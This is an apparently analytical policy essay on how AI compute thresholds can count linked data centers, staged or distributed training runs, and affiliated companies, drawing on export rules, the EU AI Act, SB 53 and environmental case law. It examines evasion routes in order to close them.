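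| Limit | 10^20 operations per second, about 101,000 H100s | 16 H100-equivalents | 12,000,000 TPP, about 758 H100s |
| Capacity that counts | All | All | Only what serves customers tied to the listed countries |
| Consequence | A report to the government | Registration, monitoring and possibly moving the chips | A license |
| Two cities with a fast link | Two facilities | One facility | One, if the operator runs them as a whole |

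The executive order's definition was the easiest to apply and to avoid. An owner could tell whether it had a cluster by looking at one building, whereas an owner under the remote access rule has to know its customers' parent companies and interpret the phrase "unified whole".

### Objections to the remote access rule

Early objections from business concern the cost of gathering this information. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that a data center's customers, and who owns those customers, may now matter as much to a chip exporter as the hardware's destination. An operator with twenty sites has to decide which of them are linked, and most of its links exist for reliability.

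Operators also have a complaint about fairness. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". A company that read the 2009 and 2014 opinions and rented chips to a Chinese customer had good reason to think it was acting lawfully. BIS can change the rule for the future, but it will have more trouble persuading a court that such a company was in breach all along.

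It is also unclear who will interpret the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Operators who want to know whether their sites are linked will ask BIS, whose staff may have to work out what another department meant.

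Supporters of tighter controls welcomed the rule. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar praised it for closing loopholes that China had used for years. He called it an important step, which leaves room for further measures.

There is a good case that the rule is too loose. A data center can lawfully rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies. At full speed, these perform about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP per day, so they would reach 10^24 FLOP, at which MIRI would ban any training, in about 15 days, and the EU's 10^25 threshold in about five months. Real training runs are slower, but a determined customer could wait. The same chips would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, however, so the limit does hold back the largest training runs, which are BIS's main concern, unless the customer combines several sites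 that the rule counts separately.

### Why MIRI added a limit on memory

MIRI changed its own definition in April 2026, after an investigation there found that sites below the 16-chip limit could jointly exceed the draft's training limit. The draft's condition on joint workloads already prohibited this, but MIRI remarked that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". An owner whom inspectors caught with one small site could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

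The old clause measured only how fast the chips calculate. The new clause also measures how much data they can hold in their own memory, and a cluster is now covered if it exceeds either limit:

total TPP > 253,440, or total memory > 1,280 GB

The memory limit is also based on the H100. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so 16 of them have 1,280 GB. The memory limit makes no difference to an owner of H100s, because the seventeenth chip exceeds both limits.

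The two clauses give different results for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's H20, designed to fit under US export limits, has 96 GB of memory. Under the old clause, an owner could hold 107 H20s without registering. Together those chips have 10,272 GB, eight times the new limit. Under the new clause, a cluster of 14 H20s is covered, so the most an owner can hold without registering is 13.

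A second measure helps because chips have different strengths. With one limit, an owner looks for the chip that offers the most useful hardware per unit of whatever the rule counts. With two, the chip has to score low on both speed and memory, which makes it less useful. BIS made a similar change in 2023 when it added performance density to TPP. The new clause still leaves out memory speed, which the H20 has plenty of, but a chip that scores low on the other two measures gains less from fast memory.

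MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. More sites mean more purchases to disguise and more technicians who might reveal the project. The exact factors are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. The direction is more certain, because fewer chips per site must mean more sites.

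MIRI describes the loophole as closed, which seems too strong. A doubled price would stop many companies but perhaps not a wealthy government that thought its security was at stake. An agreement would also have to rely heavily on the other safeguards the article lists, including tracking of existing chips, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and inspections at a party's request.

The change also burdens honest owners. Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory. A university lab with twelve H200s, or 1,692 GB in total, was below the old limit but is above the new one and would have to register. *Article II* as published on If Anyone Builds It contains no memory limit, so two versions of the definition are in circulation.

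Two details of the new wording need tidying. It gives the memory limit in H100-equivalents, which the draft defines only for speed, although the figure of 1,280 GB makes the meaning clear. The clause also refers to "accelerator memory", while the article explains this as high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind in data center chips. Gaming graphics cards usually have a different kind, so the mismatch could lead to a dispute over whether a room of them is covered.

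### Projects that add up: European impact assessment

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about when separate sites count as one. Since the 1980s, an EU directive has required an environmental impact assessment before large projects go ahead. For many types of project, member states decide which ones to assess and may use size thresholds to do so.

Ireland set such thresholds at 70 hectares for planting new forest and 50 hectares for extracting peat. The forestry threshold already had an aggregation rule. Applicants had to count any adjacent land planted by or for them in the previous three years, so a company couldn't stay under the threshold by planting 60 adjacent hectares each year.

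The European Commission sued, and in September 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96). The judges pointed out that different developers could plant forests side by side, each within 70 hectares over three years, without anyone assessing the result, and that government grants encouraged this. No peat project had undergone an assessment, although machines had made small-scale extraction much more intensive and Ireland was steadily losing valuable bog. The court held that a state exceeds its discretion if it sets thresholds by size alone and ignores projects' nature, location and cumulative effect.

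The cumulative test counts projects together if their combined effects are likely to be significant, even if they have no common owner, no link and no intention to avoid the rules. That makes sense for a bog, which shrinks by the same amount whether or not the neighbors cutting into it coordinate. The test is less well suited to computing power. Five unconnected clusters of 15 H100s do not work as a cluster of 75 unless someone connects them, so using the test on its own would burden owners whose chips pose no combined risk. It would work better as a trigger for closer review. If officials saw many clusters just under the limit in one district, they could lower the threshold there, as the Treasury can with cash reports.

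Later judgments dealt with kinds of splitting that drafters of AI agreements also face. In 2004 the court ruled against Spain, which had not assessed a 13-kilometer stretch of a much longer railway line. The judges reasoned that if states could cut a long line into short sections, both the whole and the sections would escape assessment. A 2009 case concerned a power line between Italy and Austria. The Austrian part was about 7 kilometers long, less than half the directive's 15-kilometer threshold. The court held that Austria had to assess the project because the threshold applied to the whole line on both sides of the border. An AI treaty could likewise require each party to apply its duties to a facility that spans two countries if the facility's combined capacity exceeds the limit.

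Under EU law, the Commission can take a member state to a court whose jurisdiction the state cannot refuse, and a state that ignores the judgment risks a fine. An AI treaty probably wouldn't have this means of enforcement.

### Adjacency and common control: the US Clean Air Act

American air pollution law uses fixed criteria, whereas the European court looks at effects. A plant that could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant, often 100 tons per year, is a major source and needs a more demanding permit. A company could avoid this by calling each chimney a separate plant. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations therefore treat separate activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control. All three conditions must be met, as must all of those in Executive Order 14110.

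The word "adjacent" caused the most trouble. Summit Petroleum owned a gas processing plant in Michigan and about a hundred wells, between 500 feet and eight miles away, that fed it through underground pipes. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons per year of certain pollutants, so counting even one well with it would have made it a major source. The EPA argued that the plant and the wells were adjacent because they depended on each other. In 2012 a federal appeals court disagreed by two votes to one. It held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, so depending on each other does not make two sites adjacent.

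The word "adjacent" would cause the same problem in a treaty on data centers. Two data centers in different cities may depend on each other far more closely than a gas well and a plant, but no ordinary reader would call them adjacent. A treaty meant to count connected sites as one has to specify the connection, as MIRI's draft and the remote access rule do.

The EPA later wrote a narrower test for oil and gas. Since 2016, two operations count as adjacent if they are on the same surface site, or if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. An operator can check this with a map and an equipment list, but wells farther apart stay separate even if they share equipment. For data centers, such a test would be clear but of little use, because developers can train a model across sites much farther apart.

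Common control is harder to measure than distance. In 2018 the EPA narrowed its reading of the term to the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air pollution rules. Under that reading, a landfill and an independent company next door that burns its gas can be separate sources, even if the company could not operate without the landfill. By analogy, a cloud provider and a customer who rents the whole building could argue that neither controls the other, even though the chips in the building work for one user. An AI rule that required common control for aggregation would miss such arrangements. MIRI's definition does not require it, and the remote access rule does not seem to either.

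### What inspectors can establish about a link

An inspector who visits two sites can determine with little doubt whether the machines share a building and, from serial numbers, how many chips are there and of what type. The chip counts and types give the total TPP and memory.

Inspectors can also examine the physical connection by counting the network ports that lead out of the building, reading their rated speeds and following the fiber to where it joins a telecommunications company's network. The company's contracts show how much capacity the site has leased. MIRI's bandwidth condition concerns what the equipment could carry, so this is the evidence needed to check it. The condition is therefore easier to enforce than the one on joint workloads.

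Telecommunications companies may hold records of traffic volumes, which a site's operator can't alter as easily as the site's own logs. A connection running at 25 Gbit/s all day carries 270 terabytes. Regular traffic of that size between two sites is strong evidence that they have a working relationship.

Operators routinely encrypt traffic between sites, so an outsider can see how much data moved and when, but not what it was. A nightly backup and a joint computation may move similar amounts of data, although their timing often differs. Only records of the computations could show that both sites worked on one model.

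Past links between sites are even harder to verify. If an operator unplugged a cable last month, inspectors may find an empty port and an unused length of fiber, which prove that a link was possible but not that anyone used it. Old invoices and interviews with technicians can help if inspectors have the right to request them.

It is also practically impossible to prove that two sites have no link, because almost all sites are connected through the internet. Inspectors can show that no fast private line exists and that recent traffic was low, but a determined operator can disguise where traffic goes. MIRI accepts this and claims only that inspections "may find evidence" tying one site to the rest of a network.

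All of this is harder across borders, because an inspector in one country may see heavy traffic leaving for another but have no authority to see where it arrives. BIS officers checking on chips abroad depend on the host government's cooperation. A treaty could provide for same-day visits to both sites, so that an operator could not rearrange one while inspectors were at the other.

A drafter can also reduce what inspectors have to prove. The treaty could require owners to declare every outside connection above a certain speed and the site at the other end, and make an undeclared connection a breach in itself. Inspectors who found one would not have to show what it had carried. If a declared connection links sites with the same operator, the parties could presume that the sites are one facility unless the operator, who has the records, shows otherwise.

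## Training runs: adding up stages, sites and models

Unlike a data center or a chip, a training run has no natural boundary. A developer might train a model for three months on a large general dataset, refine it on examples written by an older model, release it, and keep refining it for another year. The developer might then use the model's outputs, or parts of the model itself, to build the next one. A rule on training runs has to specify when to start and stop counting compute, and how much of the compute used for other models to include.

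### What the EU adds up

The fullest official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission can fine developers from August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

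The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. It counts any later development by the same company, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, even after release. A developer therefore can't restart the compute count by pausing a run or releasing an early version. The count never resets, unlike the Diffusion Rule's ceiling on chip purchases, which reset every January.

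As a general rule, developers must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Counts toward the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave |
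| Generating synthetic data (training material that an AI model writes) if the data is not public | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Training a parent model whose outputs this model learns from |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

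The compute used to generate discarded data also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all 100 to find those 10.

Developers can estimate the total in two ways. One uses the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × average utilization

Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days at half their peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer stops after 15 days and finishes at another site, it applies the formula to each period and adds the results. The other method, which suits many language models, multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

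Developers must make this estimate before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total for the rest of the model's life. The developer of the 9 × 10^24 model would cross the threshold if it used another 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning a year later.

The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgment. A developer who honestly reports 9.9 × 10^24 might have used almost 1.29 × 10^25. Some tolerance is unavoidable because developers make the estimate in advance, but it means that a developer who aims just below the threshold may end up above it. The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one.

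### Who answers for a modified model

Many companies build on models that others trained. If the original training compute counted toward each company's total, a small firm that adapted a large model to its own documents would take on the duties of a frontier developer. The European Commission avoids this with a one-third rule. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider, the party with legal duties under the AI Act, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

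The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and affect its risks in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A modified version of a model with systemic risk is also classed as having systemic risk if the modifier has become the provider.

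The documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional.

The rule leaves a gap when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company used only 31% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider, and the first company doesn't have to count compute that another company added independently. The guidelines also don't specify which model is the "original" when several companies modify a model in turn. If each adds 30% to the compute so far, the total more than doubles after three rounds.

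The Commission can respond by treating a smaller modification as significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Both responses require officials to notice the model and examine it, which a threshold was supposed to spare them.

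### California's shorter definition

According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good answers.

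This closed a gap in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned models, but apparently only if the starting model had already exceeded 10^26. The developer imagined earlier, who used 8 × 10^25 for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for later refinement, would have been covered by SB 53 but not by SB 1047.

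The phrase "other material modifications" lets the definition cover techniques invented after the legislature wrote it. But the definition doesn't mention synthetic data, merged models or an earlier model's outputs, so a developer near the limit has less guidance in California than in the EU.

### Four hard cases

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed fixes to the EU rule and to President Biden's executive order, which was later revoked. The paper is about techniques that save training compute, so it covers only some of the cases below.

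| Case | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer runs stages one after another | All stages count | All stages count | Fine-tuning counts if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Parts run at the same time in different places | All parts count | All parts count, by implication | No proposal |
| A model learns from an earlier model's outputs | Generating private data counts, but training the earlier model doesn't | No express rule | Cover the new model if the earlier one is above the threshold, or cut the threshold tenfold |
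| The developer merges finished models | The compute behind all of them counts | No express rule | No proposal |

#### Successive stages

Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count every bit of fine-tuning. It usually takes less than 1% of the cost of pre-training, and in December 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They looked for the smallest amount of extra compute that reliably makes a model better. In the scaling study they used, a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They treat a 2% drop in error as the smallest they can distinguish from noise, which requires

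0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more. They rounded this up to 15%, and applied it to all fine-tuning together so that a developer could not divide the work into small rounds.

The 15% rule determines whether compute counts toward the total, and the one-third rule determines who is responsible for the result.

A minimum of 15% also gives developers a second number to stay under. After pre-training with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could add 14% and reach 1.026 × 10^26 without any of the extra counting. The case for a minimum is strongest for the thousands of small users who adapt other people's models, and the EU's one-third rule exempts most of them. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training can easily record its own fine-tuning, so the EU and California lose little by counting all of it.

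Some developers enlarge a finished model by adding untrained parameters and then training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train a model of the same size from scratch. They suggest lowering the threshold for such models from 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25. The EU guidelines instead add the starting model's compute to the total, which is simpler but doesn't adjust for the saving.

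#### Simultaneous parts

Several sites can each train a copy of the same model on a different share of the data and regularly combine the changes. Four sites that each perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP this way produce one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Neither the EU's definition nor California's depends on location, so for a single developer this is legally the easiest of the four cases, although it may be the hardest to detect.

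#### Learning from an earlier model

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an older one (the teacher). Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses another 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data with it, and trains a student with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU guidelines don't count the teacher's own training, so the student's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

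Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. One is to cover any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models and others that reuse existing ones, which would make it 10^24 in the EU. Either remedy would cover the student in the example. If the teacher had used 9 × 10^24, only the lower threshold would cover the student.

Each remedy has a drawback. The teacher test could reach very small developers, because anyone can train a modest model on a leading chatbot's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos mention Orca, a model that a team of six built from the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The lower threshold is based on distillation reducing compute by "up to" ten times, but in one of their own examples, distilled models matched others with 60% less compute, a reduction of two and a half times. Cutting the threshold tenfold would treat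 those models as if they had used four times as much compute as their abilities suggest.

They also warn that a developer could train a powerful teacher, never release it, and sell only the student. The EU guidelines may cover some of these teachers, since they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Whether training a student counts as such a process is debatable. A treaty that limits training itself avoids the problem because the teacher's training run would break the limit.

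#### Merging

Developers can combine the parameters of several finished models, for example by averaging them. If a developer merges three models that each took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the total under the EU guidelines is 1.2 × 10^25. But models that merge well often share an ancestor. If the three began as one model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and each was then trained with another 10^24, the developer used 6 × 10^24 in all. The EU guidelines don't address shared ancestors, and adding the three totals would count the ancestor three times. A clause could prevent this by stating that each operation counts once.

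Another difficulty is that outsiders who merge other companies' models would normally not become providers under the one-third rule, because averaging models takes almost no compute. This applies to a hobbyist who merges two public models and to a small company that merges the models of several larger ones, unless it does so on their behalf.

### Why a complete total can mislead

Counting all compute makes splitting a run pointless, but the total may be a poor guide for officials to what a model can do. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla favor counting by default all compute that directly updates a model's parameters, with specific exceptions, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with the earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They also report that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to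 capability, because developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and letting models reason longer before answering.

A simple sum counts every operation equally. Two developers might each use 10^26 FLOP, but one might use half of it to generate data and then discard most of that data. Their models would probably differ even though the totals match. A small amount of compute can also improve a model substantially. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the pre-training compute, far below their own 15% cutoff.

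*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, raises a similar complaint and asks to end the duty to track compute for synthetic data. It argues that this compute has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix, since developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset. The Commission's example of 100 samples addresses this objection, because generating and selecting samples is part of how developers get good data. But the complaint is stronger when a developer produces one pool of data for many models and has to decide which model's total the compute counts toward.

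Counting safety training creates a worse incentive. Under the EU guidelines, fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests adds to the total like any other training, so a developer just below the threshold could stay there by doing less of it. Safety training usually adds little to the total, so few developers would face this choice, but a drafter could remove the incentive by exempting safety training up to a low cap. Without a cap, developers would have a reason to label ordinary training as safety work. Erben and colleagues warn that every counting rule encourages designs that comply on paper but defeat the rule's purpose.

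Pistillo and Villalobos would move the measure closer to capability by adjusting thresholds for each technique, including the use of more compute to answer a request. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute, and they would add that equivalent to the training total. But users may control how long a model reasons, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. They acknowledge that enforcement would be hard in mathematics and coding, where the possible savings are larger. They also note that their estimates of savings from all these techniques come from experiments not designed to measure those savings.

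A plain sum is still the better choice for a rule meant to stop splitting, because the rule only has to ensure that a developer who trains in ten parts counts the same operations as one who trains in a single run. The EU deals with capability separately by letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. A ban would need a similar procedure if it covered models as varied as those above 10^25 FLOP.

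### Finding split runs in cloud records

These definitions depend on honest reporting. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud providers and a regulator to find developers who split a run to avoid a threshold. They call this "structuring", a term from cash reporting law. They argue how the method should perform but did not test it on real or simulated workloads.

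They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network use and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect most of this.
- Providers can verify who their customers are.
- Providers share key facts about large jobs with one another or with a central body, possibly under coded identifiers instead of names.
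- Developers want a frontier model within about 18 months, so a method that stretches a secret run to three years or more has done its job.

#### Sorting jobs

The first procedure sorts jobs by whether they could be training:

1. The provider identifies the customer and checks what the customer has declared. A job that the customer declares as training gets the label "training".
2. For any other job, the provider takes three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines.
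3. The provider compares each measurement with a threshold. If all three reach it, the label is "training". If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training". Otherwise it is "non-training".

The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit, since a split run consists of smaller jobs. For a limit of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24. They argue that a customer can't avoid being flagged by disguising a job, because fake activity can only add to the measurements. The sorting therefore tends to flag too many jobs rather than too few, and they accept the extra inspections that result.

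#### Adding jobs together

The second procedure takes one customer and adds up that customer's jobs:

1. It lists the customer's jobs and finds the earliest start and the latest end.
2. For each interval within that period, it collects the jobs that might be training.
3. It adds up jobs that run one after another. If their total reaches the legal limit, or their average speed reaches a set rate, it marks the customer for inspection.
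4. It finds jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, adds them up, and applies the same two tests.
5. It combines both kinds and tests them again.

Suppose a customer submits three jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, each lasting 30 days, and the legal limit is 10^26. All three exceed 10^24, so the sorting procedure labels each one at least "potentially training". The running total is then:

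| Job | Compute | Running total | Test against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Below |
| 2 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | Below |
| 3 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Flag for inspection |

The customer would cross the limit halfway through the third job. The list includes jobs the customer has submitted but not started, so the regulator could act before the third job begins.

The speed test would trigger an inspection even sooner, on the first job alone. Seferis and Fist want the threshold set so low that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 1.06 × 10^18 per second, the full speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. Each job in the example runs about 15 times as fast as that.

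The speed test is powerful but broad. It would flag many honest AI companies, as well as a company that rented 1,100 H100s for one afternoon to simulate the weather. The test for successive jobs is also broad, because it doesn't check whether the jobs built the same model. A company that trained thirty unrelated models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would reach 1.2 × 10^26 and get a visit from inspectors. The inspectors would then have to establish whether each job started from the parameters that the previous one produced, and the provider's ordinary records don't include that.

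The procedure would need two small corrections before use. Its input list includes only running and scheduled jobs, so a customer who submitted each job after the last had finished would never have three on the list. The regulator would have to keep finished jobs on it. Step 2, which refers only to jobs labelled "potentially training", would also have to include those with the stronger label "training".

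### Customer identity and shared records

The second procedure starts from one customer identity. If three companies with the same owner each run one of the jobs, the regulator sees three customers, each using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The speed test would still flag each of them, but an inspector who looked at one company alone would find a lawful run. To add up the jobs, the regulator has to know that the companies have the same owner.

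Seferis and Fist point out that providers already keep names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses. These records identify whoever opened the account, who may be a subsidiary, a reseller or a front. An identity check for this purpose would have to trace ownership, as the US remote access rule requires for some data center customers.

Providers also have to combine their records. Seferis and Fist describe record sharing as only partly in place and expect the main obstacle to be political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on an international body and a common procedure. Coded identifiers protect customers' privacy, but unless every provider gives the same customer the same code, the central body can't tell that jobs at different providers belong together.

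Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU AI Act lets officials demand cloud providers' data or require identity checks. They also expect providers to resist measures that might expose clients' confidential information. Kryś and colleagues judged in July 2025 that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with split runs.

Developers and governments that run their own chips have no outside provider to keep such records, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as the monitoring MIRI's draft requires at declared facilities.

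### Sites that exchange little data

For jobs that run at the same time, the method depends on data traffic. In ordinary training, copies of a model exchange updates after nearly every step. If each site sent 2 terabytes of updates per step, it would send about 200,000 terabytes over a run of 100,000 steps. A technique that cut the traffic a thousandfold would still leave about 200 terabytes. Seferis and Fist argue that such amounts are detectable, especially if the exchanges happen at regular intervals.

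Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method fails, training that needs almost no exchange between sites. Developers might train parts of a model independently and combine them at the end, which is close to the merging case that the EU guidelines cover on paper. When they wrote, researchers had tested low-communication training only on small models, about a thousandth of the frontier's scale, and nobody knew whether it would work for larger ones.

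Later work makes the method look less secure. Kryś and colleagues report that startups have trained models with around 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models did worse on tests than others of similar size, and Kryś and colleagues don't know how far the techniques will scale or how likely anyone is to use them for evasion. They still consider simultaneous splitting significantly more feasible than before, and think evaders could probably disguise their communication. They call work on detection preliminary, but cite Seferis and Fist's proposal as a concrete starting point.

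Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what a treaty would have to do if developers could train dangerous models across many small sites that the treaty allows. The parties could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as MIRI has since proposed. They could also lower the permitted cluster size, but this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. Other options are to leave the search to intelligence agencies or to ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett expects skilled evaders might get around the traffic checks. The regime he describes would also restrict research that advances distributed training, because each advance makes it harder to enforce a limit on training compute.

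Officials can also compare a finished model's performance with the compute its developer declared, and investigate models that do unusually well for that amount, as Erben and colleagues suggest. This check needs no cloud records and could catch a run that the developer split among companies or merged at the end. It would also flag developers who had simply found a better method, and they would have to show their training records to prove it.

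## Developers: subsidiaries, partners and groups acting together

A rule that applies per developer needs a test for when several companies count as one. Otherwise, a group could hide a large chip order or training run by splitting it among subsidiaries, which are cheap to set up. Under existing laws, whether companies count as one depends on who owns them, who controls them, or whether they act together.

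### Who owns the shares

Foreign companies on the US Entity List can't receive export-controlled American goods without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to extend a listing to a company's branches but not to its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is "legally distinct". BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) describes how listed companies could set up new foreign companies to evade the restrictions, and how BIS had to keep publishing rules to add the new names.

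From September 29, 2025, the affiliates rule covered any foreign entity "owned, directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate, 50 percent or more" by listed companies. The Treasury had long used the same test for sanctions.

In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. If the restrictions on A and B differ, the stricter ones apply. The restrictions also cover Company D, because C owns half of it. A and B together have only a 25% economic interest in D, but BIS doesn't multiply the percentages along the chain. The rule therefore covers every company in a chain of 50% holdings, however long. It doesn't cover a company in which A holds 49% and no other listed company has a stake.

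BIS tried to limit that gap by treating a large minority stake, or shared board members, as a red flag that obliges an exporter to look further. An exporter who can't find out the percentage has to resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception. Even an honest mistake can make the exporter liable, whereas the cash rule holds a bank only to what it knows. BIS estimated that the change to the Entity List would bring 170 more license applications a year, but most of the cost comes from researching customers who turn out to need no license. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* that BIS hadn't said how much research was enough. It hoped a small exporter could rely on a public internet search.

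The rule applied for six weeks. After the United States and China reached a trade truce, BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). A year later BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the same truce. As of December 2026, a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company is again outside the restrictions unless BIS lists it by name. Six weeks was too short to tell whether the rule would have stopped evasion, but its suspension shows that governments may bargain over a counting rule as they would over a tariff.

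The affiliates rule adds up owners' stakes to decide whether a company is covered. It doesn't add up what the covered companies do, because the restrictions apply to each of them from the first controlled item. A drafter who copied the test into a threshold rule for AI developers would need to add a clause that combines the companies' activity.

### Who makes the decisions

California's SB 53 counts affiliated companies together, but only for revenue. Its stricter duties apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, "collectively had annual gross revenues in excess ..." in the previous calendar year, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, according to the text on the legal database CounselStack.

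SB 53 doesn't define control or set an ownership percentage for it. Federal securities rules define affiliates in almost the same words as SB 53, and they define control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through shares, by contract or otherwise. A court would probably borrow that definition.

A 50 percent ownership test and a control test can give different results for the same company. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the business and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, but the foundation appoints the board. The ownership test would connect neither of them to OpenAI, while the control test would connect the foundation. But the control test is harder to apply. If a cloud provider owned 30% of a developer, supplied all its computing power and could veto its other partnerships,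 officials would have to read the contracts, and careful lawyers could disagree about what they mean.

SB 53 may also have a gap on compute. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. Suppose a parent company has one subsidiary use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another use 4 × 10^25 to refine the result. The model is above the threshold, but neither subsidiary has used that much. A regulator could argue that the parent initiated the training and intended to use the total. The legislature could have avoided this dispute by writing "together with its affiliates" into the compute test as well.

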